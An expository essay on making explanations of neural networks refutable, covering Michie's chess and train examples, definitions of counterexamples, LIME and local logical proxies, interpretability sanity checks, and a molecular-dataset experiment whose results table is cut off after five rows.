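# Refutable explanations of neural networks: symbolic proxies and self-explaining networks

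## Why explanations of neural networks should be open to refutation

A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting a large set of numbers until its outputs match the known answers to a set of examples. Neural networks now read X-rays, transcribe speech and translate text, often very accurately, but a doctor or an engineer cannot tell from the numbers why a network gave a particular answer. Explainable machine learning is the field that tries to supply these reasons. Here, an explanation means an answer together with a stated reason for it. An explanation is refutable if the reason is definite enough that somebody could show it to be wrong or incomplete, usually with a counterexample.

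### Thompson's table

The demand for refutable answers is older than today's networks and goes back at least to Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine intelligence. *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) describes a chess program that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented at a computing conference in Toronto in 1977. The program played a single endgame, king and queen against king and rook. Thompson had no complete set of rules for this endgame, so he had a computer work backwards through all of its possible positions, about four million, and store a best move for each in a table. To play, the program looked up the current position and made the stored move.

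The side with the queen can force a win from all but a few starting positions, and masters expect to win against anyone. Thompson gave his program the rook and invited two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to play the queen. They tried many times and could not win, although every position they faced was winning. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* includes a similar recollection of a New Jersey tournament, which it places in the early 1980s, where top players called the win easy and then failed to find it. Players learn never to separate king and rook in this endgame, but Thompson's program did so repeatedly and held out. Berliner and Day wanted to know its strategy, but the only answer available was "It's in the table."

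Anyone could have inspected any entry, and the entries were good chess, but the masters lacked a reason in their own terms, for instance that White must now drive the enemy king to the edge of the board. In a game this causes only some embarrassment. Michie and Johnston imagine two supervisors of an automated system in transport or defence, which one day does the equivalent of separating its king and rook. The supervisors cannot tell whether this is a malfunction or a brilliant move, and they have no way to find out if the system only repeats its answer. Michie and Johnston therefore demand that the decisions of such systems be "not only scrutable but refutable", meaning that people must be able to inspect the decisions and, where they are wrong, show that they are.

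In *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message*, Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera (2022) slightly adapt Michie's demand for refutable decisions by requiring every decision to come with an explanation of the form "A because R". They treat refuting the decision as equivalent to refuting the explanation, although a right decision may come with a wrong reason. They focus on decision support, in which a tool advises a specialist, such as a clinician, who makes the final decision. They take the specialist's refutation of an explanation as a sign that the specialist understood it.

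Neural networks pose a special difficulty for this scheme because training produces internal quantities that people have no names for. For these, Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera ask for an explanation that is "at least refutable in principle", and they suggest two ways to provide one. The first is to fit a separate, readable model that agrees with the network, at least for cases close to the one in question. They cite the 2016 paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin that introduced LIME, a method for building such a model whenever someone asks about a prediction. The second is to build a "self-explaining" network, whose internal parts each have a clear meaning, and they cite 2018 work by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. They make this proposal in a footnote and don't argue that either approach works. The same paper calls it an open question how far purely neural methods can support this sort of exchange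 with people.

### Where an opaque answer may be good enough

Michie did not want reasons in every case, and he and Johnston distinguish a table of facts from a table of strategies. A table of facts might pair each pattern from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that helps chemists identify substances, with the compound that produces it. A chemist who asks why and gets no reply will be exasperated, but nothing worse is likely to follow. The exasperation may even goad chemists into building new theories to explain the table, which Michie and Johnston count as a gain for science. A lack of reasons becomes dangerous when the table pairs situations with actions and somebody has to decide whether to intervene.

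Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera concede that explanations may not be necessary for ARDA, a tool that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and helps to sort patients in settings where one clinician sees thousands a day. Its developers trained it on labels from more than 100 clinicians, and it has been through a clinical trial. They attribute a more sweeping position to Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who they say hold that current explanation methods are unfit for purpose in medicine and that doctors should treat these systems like drugs whose mechanism nobody understands but which have passed randomised trials.

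A good trial is better evidence of a tool's overall accuracy than any number of plausible reasons. But it measures average performance, which is little help to a clinician who suspects that her patient is an exception. The case for refutable explanations is strongest where a person has the authority to overrule a single answer and knows enough to judge when to do so.

### Michalski's trains

A toy problem lets us state exactly what an explanation contains. In 1977, Ryszard Michalski and J. B. Larson published ten drawings of trains, five eastbound and five westbound. The task is to find a rule that distinguishes the eastbound trains from the westbound ones. According to *INDUCE Trains Data set* (1994), the description that accompanies the data, a rule may use the number of cars, their order, and each car's length, shape, wheels and loads. A car is short or long, open or closed, and may carry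 circles, triangles, rectangles or hexagons.

A feature is a property that a case has or lacks, such as "has a short closed car". A clause is a rule of the form "conclusion if condition and condition". Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2018), in *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information*, write the best-known rule for the trains as a clause:

Class(x, East) ← Has_Car(x, y), Short(y), Closed(y)

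The arrow means "if" and the commas mean "and". Train x is eastbound if it has a car y that is short and closed. The letter y stands for the same car throughout, so one car must have both properties. A train counts as westbound if no clause establishes that it is eastbound.

A symbolic model consists of readable statements or of a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in an answer. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) recounts how Michie, who considered such models very important, graded machine learning in 1988 by what people gain from it. In "weak" learning, a system only improves its own performance. In "strong" learning, it must also present what it has learned in a form that people can follow, which Michie assumed would be symbolic. In "ultra-strong" learning, it must also help people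 perform better themselves.

A readable rule can still be wrong. Michie printed the ten train drawings in the computer press in the 1980s, and readers sent him their rules, four of which he listed in an open letter of July 1994. Under Theory A, the clause above, a train is eastbound if it has a short closed car and westbound otherwise. Under Theory B, a train is westbound if it has two cars or a corrugated roof. Under Theory C, it is eastbound if it carries more than two kinds of load. Under Theory D, it is westbound if the total number of sides of all its loads, counting a circle as one, divides 60. All four rules fit the ten trains. Michie advised taking the simplest for the time being and testing it on new trains.

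Researchers still use the format. *SLR* (2025) gives language models descriptions of trains and asks for one logical rule that separates the two directions.

### Why the weights give no reason

A neural network can do the same task by arithmetic. Each feature enters as a 1 or a 0. The network is made of units, each of which multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and passes on the total after a simple adjustment, such as replacing a negative total with zero. Hidden units lie between the inputs and the final output, and a deep network has several layers of them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the known answers. In ordinary training, nobody decides what a given hidden unit should respond to.

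Here is a network with invented weights, far smaller than any in use. Input c is 1 if the train has a short closed car, and t is 1 if it carries a triangular load. Two hidden units compute

h₁ = max(0, 1.9c + 0.7t − 1.0)

h₂ = max(0, −0.8c + 1.5t − 0.2)

and the output is 1.1h₁ − 0.9h₂. An output above zero means eastbound, anything else westbound. There are only four possible inputs:

| Short closed car (c) | Triangular load (t) | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
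|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.31 | eastbound |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.99 | eastbound |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 | −1.17 | westbound |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | westbound |

A triangular load raises the output from 0.99 to 1.31 on a train with a short closed car, but lowers it from 0 to −1.17 on a train without one. No single weight shows this, so someone has to work through the whole calculation to find it. That is feasible with two features, but with thirty the table would have more than a billion rows. Even a person who knows a great deal about trains has nothing to dispute, because "this weight is 1.5" is a correct statement about the network that no example of a train could refute.

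Printing out every step does not help either. Michie and Johnston note that a chess program that searches ahead can print its complete analysis, but nobody could take in the perhaps one million positions it contains. They also say that operators made more mistakes during the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant because alarms, meter readings and printouts overwhelmed them. Translating the whole network into logic may not help, because a symbolic model that copies a network exactly may be no easier to understand than the network itself, as Srinivasan, Vig and Bain warn. This is why a model that has to agree with the network only near one case is attractive.

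### Three things an explanation can claim

Suppose someone explains one of this small network's answers with "eastbound, because it has a short closed car". This explanation is ambiguous, and how we interpret it determines what would refute it.

An explanation may be a claim about outputs, for example that the network answers "eastbound" for trains with a short closed car and "westbound" for the rest. The table shows that this is true for every possible input. A single train with a short closed car for which the network answered "westbound" would have refuted it. A readable model fitted to a network's answers primarily makes this kind of claim, though usually only for inputs near the one being explained.

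The explanation may instead be a claim about computation, that the network arrives at "eastbound" from the short closed car alone. This is false because the triangular load also changes both hidden units and the size of the output, although it happens never to push the output across zero. No list of the network's answers would expose the error; finding it requires examining the values of the hidden units and the output. Self-explaining networks are an attempt to make claims about computation true by construction.

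Most people who hear the sentence will probably take it as a claim about the world, that trains with a short closed car are eastbound and other trains are not. Whether that claim is true does not depend on the network. Michie tested it in 1994 by adding ten new trains. A program by Stephen Muggleton generated them, and Michie sorted them by a secret rule. Theories A, B, C and D all failed on the enlarged set. *On the Rails* (Michie, 1994) reports that Theory A correctly left out the five new westbound trains but missed two of the five new eastbound ones. So among all twenty trains, every train with a short closed car was still eastbound, but the "otherwise westbound" half of the rule was false. A computer program by Bernhard Pfahringer produced the winning repair. In Michie's plain-English version, an eastbound train has a short car that is either closed or comes behind a car with a triangular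 load.

The small network reproduces Theory A exactly. Anyone who checked the explanation against the network's answers would find no errors, but would still get the direction of those two trains wrong.

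## What counts as refuting an explanation

Theory A failed on Michie's enlarged set because it missed two eastbound trains. A rule can also fail in the opposite direction, by taking in a westbound train. Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera base their definition of refutation on these two errors. To refute an explanation of the form "A because R", somebody has to produce a counterexample of one of two kinds:

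- R is too specific if another case has the same correct answer but R does not yield that answer for it.
- R is too general if it yields the answer A for a case whose correct answer is something else.

The correct answers come from an "oracle", an imagined source that is never wrong but slow and expensive to consult. In medicine, a biopsy might come close. The oracle gives no reason beyond "A is true", and Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera exempt its answers from refutation.

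### Two trains

Srinivasan, Baskar and colleagues (2022), in *Composition of Relational Features with an Application to Explaining Black-Box Predictors*, take one eastbound and one westbound train from Michalski's problem and work out four features for each:

| Feature | Train 1 (eastbound) | Train 2 (westbound) |
|---|---|---|
| Has a short car | true | true |
| Has a closed car | true | true |
| Has a short car and has a closed car | true | true |
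| Has a car that is both short and closed | true | false |

Suppose someone says that train 1 is eastbound because it has a short car and has a closed car. Both parts are true of train 1. They are also true of train 2, which is westbound, so the reason is too general and train 2 is the counterexample. "Has a car that is both short and closed" holds only of train 1 and survives. The surviving reason is Theory A, whose clause uses the letter y for both properties. The reason that failed needs a second letter:

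Class(x, East) ← Has_Car(x, y), Has_Car(x, z), Short(y), Closed(z)

Here y and z may stand for different cars. Train 2 satisfies the clause with a short, open car and a long, closed car.

By the definition above, Theory A is too specific because it missed two eastbound trains. This is fair because Theory A adds "otherwise westbound", but the same definition would be unfair to many good rules. Pfahringer's winning rule gives two ways for a train to be eastbound, and each covers trains that the other misses. If someone cited just one of them as the reason for a particular train, that reason could be refuted, even though the whole rule is right about all twenty trains. A missed case should count against a reason only if the speaker claimed there was no other way to get the same answer.

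The two definitions also leave out a simpler mistake. A tool might correctly classify a train as eastbound but give as its reason a short closed car that the train doesn't have. The rule may be fine, and checking this one train is enough to expose the error. Such mistakes are likely when a network has to detect features in an image. A radiologist who complains that a tool has overlooked a cloudy patch on an X-ray is pointing one out. It is therefore safer to count as a refutation any demonstration that the stated reason is wrong or incomplete. Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera set much the same minimum.

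### Who supplies the correct answer

Finding a counterexample requires a correct answer to compare with, and the source of that answer depends on what the explanation claims. For example, a bad network might answer "eastbound" for every train with a short car and a closed car, even if they are different cars. It would get train 1 right and train 2 wrong. A proxy, which is a readable model fitted to the network's answers, might then explain them with the reason "because it has a short car and has a closed car".

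This is false as a claim about the world, and train 2 refutes it. It is correct as a claim about the network's outputs, and train 2 is further evidence for it, because the network outputs "eastbound" there. A user who changed the proxy to require one car with both properties would get a rule that classifies trains better but describes the network less accurately. The reason is still untested as a claim about the network's computation. The network might be counting wheels, if the number of wheels matched the presence of short and closed cars on every train tried.

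We can test a claim about the network's outputs by running the network again, which takes almost no effort. To test a claim about the world, such as which way a train is going, we have to find out where the train is actually going. Testing a claim about the network's computation requires measurements inside the network, usually with an intervention, which means setting an internal value by hand and watching the output.

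Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera's oracle classifies the cases themselves, so their refutations test claims about the world. But one of their two suggestions for neural networks is a proxy. When a clinician refutes a proxy's reason with a biopsy result, the error may be the network's, and the proxy may have reported it accurately. The refutation still helps her decide whether to follow the advice, but it doesn't show an engineer whether the proxy describes the network.

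### What "refutable" does not mean

It is good for an explanation to be refutable. A refutable explanation is refuted only once somebody has produced the evidence against it. Theory A was refutable from the start, but nothing refuted it until Michie added the new trains. A true explanation is refutable too, because we can say what a counterexample would look like, even though nobody will ever find one.

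An explanation can also correctly describe a network's outputs without being faithful, that is, without correctly describing its inner computation. The small network with the triangular load was an example.

An explanation's readability depends only on its wording, but its intelligibility also depends on whether the recipient can confirm it, refute it or learn from it. Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera therefore treat intelligibility as a relation between the provider of the information, the information and its recipient. "Eastbound, because it has a pleasing shape" is readable, but nobody can refute it until people agree which shapes are pleasing. A radiologist can use "ground-glass opacity", a hazy area on a lung image, as a reason, but her patient probably can't.

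### Reasons that are hard to refute

Some purported explanations make no claim that could be refuted. A common example is the heat map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe a map that highlights a cat's ears, from which a viewer concludes that the network recognises cats by their ears. That conclusion is the viewer's inference, and the explanation becomes refutable only when someone adds a prediction, for instance that the network will stop answering "cat" if the ears are covered.

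Heat maps can look right for reasons that have nothing to do with the network. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced all of a network's learned weights with random ones and, separately, trained networks on shuffled labels. Many heat-map methods produced nearly the same maps as before. The maps often resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines in an image without using a trained network. People look at outlines too, so such a map will seem sensible whatever the network has learned.

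There is also some confusion about whether a heat map explains a network's outputs or how the network computes them. Leavitt and Morcos endorse the requirement that two networks with identical outputs should get identical maps, which many methods fail to meet. But a method that meets it cannot distinguish between networks that reach the same answers in different ways, so its maps could support at most claims about outputs.

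An explanation in words, such as "Malignant, because the image looked suspicious", may still be impossible to refute. To test it, a second person must be able to tell which images are suspicious without first seeing the network's answers. If radiologists have agreed criteria for "suspicious", they can try to refute the explanation by looking for a suspicious image that turned out to be harmless. If the word only means "like the images that the network labels malignant", no such image can exist. The explanation then amounts to "A is true", which Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera allow only the oracle to give as a reason.

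A rule gradually stops being refutable if its defender can keep adding exceptions without limit. Suppose a defender of Theory A handles the two eastbound trains that don't fit it by adding "and these two trains are also eastbound", and promises to do the same for any others. The amended rule fits all twenty trains, and no future train can count against it. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability the mark of a scientific statement, objected to such ad hoc rescues in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He accepted an added assumption only if it made the theory more testable.

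Pfahringer's repair also adds to Theory A, but it passes Popper's test because it adds a general condition that the next train could contradict. So a long list of exceptions is not objectionable in itself. PEIRS, a decision-support tool for pathology, accumulated about 2,000 rules and exceptions over roughly four years, each prompted by a pathologist's feedback. Such a correction remains refutable as long as it states a condition that later cases can meet, instead of naming the case that prompted it.

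Researchers can also rescue a claim by quietly weakening it after it fails a test. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, guards against this by fixing numerical thresholds before the analysis. A claim that misses its threshold has failed and cannot be "silently re-scoped to a weaker form". The study credits this rule with three of its most useful results, including a clear negative answer to one of its own conjectures.

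### Refutation as a sign of understanding

Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera state the link between refuting and understanding as an axiom: if the human refutes the machine's explanation, then the explanation is intelligible to the human. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A tool gives a person an answer together with a reason.
2. The person refutes the reason.
3. Nobody can refute a reason without understanding it.
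4. Therefore the reason was intelligible to this person.

The axiom is attractive because an observer can see the first two steps, whereas understanding is hard to observe and people judge their own understanding poorly. The conclusion depends on the third step, which is an assumption about people.

Under the axioms in the 2022 paper, an explanation is intelligible to its recipient if the recipient refutes it or performs better because of it. In 2023, Baskar and colleagues added confirmation as a third test, bringing the number of axioms to six. Three axioms apply the tests to a person who receives a machine's explanation, and three apply them to a machine that receives a person's explanation. Baskar and colleagues call the list a partial specification because an explanation may be intelligible even if it meets none of the tests. Confirmation seems to be the weakest test, because a person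 can agree with an explanation she has not read.

Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera consider the objection that the axiom is circular, since no one could refute an explanation that was not already intelligible. They reply that the axiom is a conditional statement, not a definition of intelligibility. Understanding is necessary for refuting, so refuting is sufficient for inferring understanding, much as a correct translation is sufficient evidence that the translator knows the language. Refuting is not necessary for understanding, because a person may understand an explanation without refuting it. I think this reply answers the objection, but it relies entirely on step 3.

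The other objection is that refuting a reason does not show that it was intelligible. Suppose a clinician already knows from a biopsy that a lump is benign. The tool answers "malignant" and gives a reason, and she dismisses both without reading the reason. The definition of "too general" permits this because the counterexample may be the case under discussion. Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera equate rejecting the answer with refuting the reason, so by the axiom the reason was intelligible to her, even if it was gibberish. Replying that refutation is sufficient but not necessary for intelligibility does not answer the objection, which denies that it is sufficient.

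Baskar and colleagues largely concede the point. They observe in a footnote that a message of refutation alone doesn't show whether the recipient understood a proof and disagreed with it or could not follow it. They also imagine a "lucky machine" that gets the answer right by chance and offers a nonsensical reason, which the human refutes by supplying a correct one. The nonsense would be intelligible under their six axioms, but not under the message protocol in the same paper, where refutations alone are never proof of intelligibility.

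A stricter notion of refuting would make step 3 more plausible. The clinician could be required to show that the reason applies to the case and that the answer is still wrong. She would then have to check each condition in the reason against the image, which is impossible if the conditions are gibberish. A counterexample from a different patient would be even better evidence, because she would have to use the reason to find it. This would mean extra work for a busy specialist, who may only have time to say that the answer is wrong.

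### Testing claims about the inside of a network

Researchers who study the internal workings of networks face the same problem, but they have no clinician to object to their explanations. Leavitt and Morcos argue that the field has relied too much on appealing pictures and intuitions, and they show how to turn a vague idea into a claim that could be refuted. Their example is neurons (a network's units) that respond selectively to one feature.

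The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how deep networks function cannot be refuted, because "foundation" has no definite meaning. A slightly better version predicts that such neurons exist, but some would probably turn up by chance. The next version predicts that switching these neurons off will make a network less accurate. The strongest version also predicts which objects will be affected and by how much. Switching off neurons that respond to curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. This version includes a rival hypothesis, that the network represents curves by a pattern across many neurons, in which case suppressing the pattern should do more damage than switching off single neurons.

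In earlier experiments, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks while discouraging single neurons from specialising in one class of image. The networks largely worked without such neurons, and some performed better. Researchers who only looked for specialised neurons would have found them and might have thought them essential.

Even a precise prediction does little to support an explanation if it would have come true anyway. That is why findings are tested against a null hypothesis, an uninteresting alternative that could also account for them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent signs of brain activity related to emotion, because they had run many comparisons without correcting for chance. The equivalent test for a neural network is to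 apply an explanation method to a copy with random weights, which has learned nothing, and see whether the method still produces an explanation.

The proposed test repeats this with many random copies. If B is the number of copies and k is the number that score at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. With 100 copies, p cannot fall below 1/101, or about 0.01.

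One experiment applied the test to BERT, a language model, using film reviews. At each layer, a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off a network's internal values, had to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the 100 random copies. So each layer may contain information about sentiment, but the probe's success is no evidence that training put it there. When the task was to identify parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

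*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) found a similar problem with a popular tool. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks down a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at a time, which researchers then try to name. The paper compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose features or activity patterns had been partly fixed at random. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the network's behaviour. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. A high score on these measures therefore does little to refute the suspicion that the features are arbitrary.

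Claims about circuits, small parts of a network that supposedly carry out one task, have fared better. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested six published circuits for whether they preserve the network's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to them, and whether they contain anything superfluous. Circuits built into a network by hand met all three criteria, while those discovered in trained networks met them to varying degrees.

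An explanation can beat a random network without ruling out rival explanations. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, discuss a network that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine "el doctor". Someone alleges that the network is biased and chose the masculine form because the person was a doctor. Suppose that one neuron controls the choice, and that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would support the allegation, or to men, which would not. Testing the network on sentences like those in the training data cannot show which explanation is right, but testing it on a sentence about a female doctor could. Lee and colleagues add that many features in current research are also non-specific, so that changing one affects several behaviours, or inconsistent,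 so that the same change works on one input and fails on a similar one.

Sometimes no available test can separate rival explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* regards this as a deeper problem than false positives, because large networks often contain several mechanisms that could each produce the same behaviour. It recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit equally well. Preferring simpler explanations, as Michie advised for the trains, does not always help, because many incompatible circuits can be both accurate and minimal.

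The evidence also has to match the claim. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, sets different requirements for claims about what a feature means and claims about what it does. A description of a feature's meaning has to hold on new examples and distinguish the feature from its neighbours. Some published descriptions correctly predict when a feature is active but also fit unrelated features, so they are too general, like "has a short car and has a closed car". A claim about what a feature does has to concern the computation of the unmodified network, and a good description of the feature's meaning cannot establish such a claim.

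## Fitting a symbolic model around one prediction

Theory A happens to reproduce every answer of the small network with two inputs. Researchers once hoped to find a readable equivalent like this for any network. In 1994, for example, Sebastian Thrun published a method for translating a network into rules guaranteed to correspond to it.

Exact translations quickly become very long. Suppose a unit switches on whenever at least five of its ten input features are present. A clause joins its conditions with "and", so an exact translation needs a separate clause for each of the 252 ways to choose five features out of ten.

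Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik's 1996 program TREPAN approximates a network with a decision tree, treating the network's answers as the correct ones. At each branch it looks for a question that separates the cases by the network's answer. If too few training cases reach a branch, TREPAN generates more and runs the network on them. It always extends the tree where another question is likely to increase fidelity to the network the most, and it stops when the tree reaches a set size. Its questions can take the form "Does the case have at least five of these ten features?", which replaces the 252 clauses with one line.

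An approximation avoids the unreadability of an exact copy, but it may be inaccurate if the available features cannot express what the network does. In *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines*, Srinivasan and colleagues argue that both problems get worse with modern networks, which have many layers and inputs. They therefore fit a model around a single prediction instead of the whole network.

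### LIME

LIME, the 2016 method that builds a proxy on request, only requires it to agree with the network on the case in question and on similar ones. To find out how the network treats similar cases, LIME makes many altered copies of the original, for instance by deleting words from a text or blanking out parts of a photograph, and runs the network on each copy. It then chooses the readable model that minimises

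L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over the altered copies, and the symbols mean the following:

- x is the case to explain, and z is an altered copy of it.
- f(z) is the network's numerical output for z, and g(z) is the output of a candidate proxy, usually a weighted sum of a few features.
- πₓ(z) is a weight that shrinks as z becomes less similar to x, so that errors on close copies count for more.
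- L is therefore the proxy's total squared error near x.
- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features in the sum or the depth of a tree.

The small network with the triangular load makes a convenient test. Take the train that has both a short closed car (c = 1) and a triangular load (t = 1), for which the output is 1.31. Only four inputs are possible, so we can use all of them. Let the train itself have weight 1, the two trains that differ from it in one feature ½ each, and the train that differs in both ¼. The weighted sum with the smallest error is

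g = −0.66 + 1.98c − 0.18t

The symbolic model's output is above zero exactly when the network's is, so the two give the same answer in all four cases. Including the triangular load reduces the error only from 0.262 to 0.247. A penalty of 0.02 per feature would therefore remove that feature, and the explanation would become "eastbound, because it has a short closed car".

The triangular load counts towards "eastbound" for this train, but without the penalty its coefficient is −0.18, which would lead a reader to conclude the opposite. The sum gets the sign wrong because the load lowers the output on trains without a short closed car, and those trains also influence the fit. If the weights fall off faster, to 0.1 and 0.01 instead of ½ and ¼, the coefficient of t becomes +0.18. So a proxy can match every answer and still mislead about a feature, and the sign it gives that feature can depend on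 how quickly the weights fall off.

### From weighted sums to clauses

A weighted sum can't express that one car is both short and closed unless somebody supplies that combination as a feature. Srinivasan and colleagues keep LIME's idea of explaining one prediction at a time, but their proxy is a logical clause. They explain a deep relational machine, a deep network whose inputs are true-or-false features defined by relations between the parts of a case. For a molecule, one such feature might be "has a seven-membered ring connected to a lactone ring". The proxy uses the same features as the network.

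To explain the network's answer for a new case, the method goes through these steps:

1. Work out which features are true of the case. These are its active features.
2. Collect the neighbourhood, which consists of all training cases whose features differ from those of the new case in at most k places. The number of differing places is the Hamming distance.
3. Run the network on every neighbour, and separate the neighbours that get the same answer as the new case from those that get a different one. The correct answers play no part.
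4. Search through conjunctions of active features ("this feature and that one") for those that best reproduce the separation. A case with n active features has 2ⁿ − 1 possible conjunctions, so the program follows only the most promising ones and returns the best five.
5. If several conjunctions do equally well, prefer the one whose conditions an expert considers most relevant.

A rule is locally consistent if it yields the network's answer for every neighbour in the same-answer group and for no neighbour in the other group. That is often too much to ask, so fidelity measures how close a rule comes:

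fidelity = (same-answer neighbours the rule covers + other neighbours it leaves out) / all neighbours

In LIME, "local fidelity" refers to an error. Here it is a share of agreements, so higher is better.

Perfect fidelity is sometimes impossible because the rules can use only active features. Suppose a neighbour has every feature of the new case plus one more, and the extra feature makes the network change its answer. Any conjunction of active features that is true of the new case is also true of this neighbour, so no rule of this form can exclude it. To exclude the neighbour, a rule would need a "not", as in "has a short car and does not have a triangular load".

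Using real training cases as neighbours avoids a weakness of LIME, which flips features at random and so can create impossible cases, such as a train with a short closed car but no short car. We learn nothing about trains from the network's output for such a case. Srinivasan and colleagues make the same point about chemistry, where the cases have to be real molecules. Unrealistic cases also make LIME easier to deceive, because a developer can build a network that behaves differently on them. The drawback of using real cases is that very few may be nearby.

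### Two trains and a third

Srinivasan and colleagues illustrate local consistency with the first two eastbound trains in Michalski's drawings. They use three features: has a short car, has a closed car, and has a long car. All three are true of train 1, but train 2 has no long car. Suppose that the network answers "eastbound" for both and that train 2 is the only neighbour of train 1. Keeping only the features that the two trains share gives

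Class(x, East) ← Has_Short_Car(x), Has_Closed_Car(x)

or "eastbound, because it has a short car and has a closed car". This rule is locally consistent, but so are "has a short car" and "has a closed car" on their own. Two trains cannot decide between them.

Now add a third train, with a short open car and a long closed car, and suppose that the network calls it westbound. On the three features above it is identical to train 1, so a network with only those inputs would have to give both trains the same answer. The network therefore needs a fourth input, and the comparison becomes:

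| Feature | Train 1 | Train 2 | Train 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a short car | true | true | true |
| Has a closed car | true | true | true |
| Has a long car | true | false | true |
| Has a car that is both short and closed | true | true | false |
| Network's answer | eastbound | eastbound | westbound |

Trains 2 and 3 each differ from train 1 in one feature, so both are neighbours even when k is 1. The rule "has a short car and has a closed car" is too general because it also covers train 3. It agrees with the network on one of the two neighbours, so its fidelity is 0.5. A locally consistent rule must include "has a car that is short and closed" to exclude train 3, and must not require a long car, so that it covers train 2. Four conjunctions meet these conditions, and they are equivalent because any train with a short closed car has a short car and a closed car.

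Train 3 refutes the rule "has a short car and has a closed car" as a claim about the network's outputs, whatever the train's true direction. But it counts as evidence only because it is in the neighbourhood of train 1. The rule is worded as if it applied to every train, although the method supports it only in that neighbourhood. If the network classified a very different train with a short car and a closed car as westbound, a defender could fairly reply that the rule was never meant for that train. A proxy is therefore refutable only if its neighbourhood is stated. To tell whether her counterexample is close enough, a specialist would need the value of k and the full list of features, and with thousands of features she could not judge this by eye.

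### Letting an expert break ties

When several rules fit the neighbours equally well, the term Ω in LIME's formula favours the simpler ones. Srinivasan and colleagues think that a short rule may still use conditions that are irrelevant to the problem, so they ask an expert to rank the conditions. R. D. King of the University of Manchester did this for their experiments. For predicting whether a chemical causes cancer, for example, he put atoms and bonds at level 1, functional groups and rings at level 2, known warning signs of carcinogenicity at level 3, and the outcomes of genetic tests at level 4.

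A rule's relevance is the range from its least relevant condition to its most relevant one. A rule with higher fidelity always ranks above one with lower fidelity. Between rules with the same fidelity, one ranks above another if neither end of its relevance range is lower and at least one end is higher. For trains, suppose "short" and "closed" are at level 2, and wheels and loads are at level 1. Then "has a short car" has the range 2 to 2 and, at equal fidelity, ranks above "has a triangular load", which has the range 1 to 1.

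King also objected to rules that "mix apples and oranges together", so long rules can be split into named groups of conditions. A rule about a short car, a closed car, a car with three wheels and a triangular load is easier to understand if the first two conditions form one group and the last two another. Grouping doesn't change which cases the rule covers, so its fidelity stays the same, but the group with "short" and "closed" has the range 2 to 2, which raises the relevance of the whole. Pairing "closed" with the wheels and "short" with the load would not help.

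Ranking rules by relevance makes explanations easier to accept, but it can do so by hiding a faulty reason behind the network's prediction. Suppose that the network responds to the number of wheels, and that among the neighbours the wheel count correlates perfectly with having a short closed car. Rules about either feature then have perfect fidelity, and the ranking selects the one about the short closed car because it sounds more sensible. A specialist would have objected to the rule about wheels at once, but she never sees it.

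### The experiment on seven datasets

Srinivasan and colleagues tried the method on seven collections of molecules, each with a few hundred to a few thousand cases. The tasks include predicting whether a compound causes mutations (Mut188) or cancer (Canc330), and comparing possible drugs for Alzheimer's disease (Amine, Choline, Scop and Toxic). The networks were small by current standards, with three or four hidden layers of 6 to 15 units, but most had more than 2,000 inputs.

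The experiment used tenfold cross-validation. Each dataset was split into ten parts, and for each part, a network was trained on the other nine and its answers on that part were explained. The table gives averages. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for neighbours that differ in at most 5 features, and the second is for those that differ in at most 10.

| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Neighbours | Conditions in the rule | Fidelity | Share of choices changed by relevance (k = 5) |
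|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mut188 | 0.91 | 5 / 20 | 1 / 2 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Canc330 | 0.68 | 3 / 27 | 1 / 3 | 0.99 / 0.92 | 0.77 |
| DssTox | 0.70 | 19 / 83 | 3 / 4 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Amine | 0.89 | 9 / 23 | 2 / 2 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Choline | 0.81 | 14 / 53 | 2 / 3 | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.27 |
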